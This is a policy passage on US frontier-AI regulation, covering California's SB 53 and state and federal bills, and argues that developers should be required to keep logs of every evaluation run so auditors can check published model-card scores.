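California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. This preserves what a company wrote in its reports and then removed, but the law does not require companies to keep a record of every test they run.

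A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A regulator can check whether a company kept a commitment to record every variant it tests, but has nothing to enforce if the framework says only that the company "may consider" doing so. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most of the frameworks.

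New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of all three states cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Draft guidelines on benchmark testing from NIST, the US federal standards agency, are voluntary.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require model cards and independent audits. The bill's sponsors did not list a record of unpublished test runs among its main requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, covers a revised version and two other proposals, including a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act that would put government evaluators inside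 AI companies.

If any of these bills passes, auditors and evaluators will be able to check a model card against the runs behind it only if the company has kept records of those runs. Requiring companies to log every run that could have supplied a published score, and to keep the log for five years as California already requires for redacted text, would make such checks possible without making the log public.
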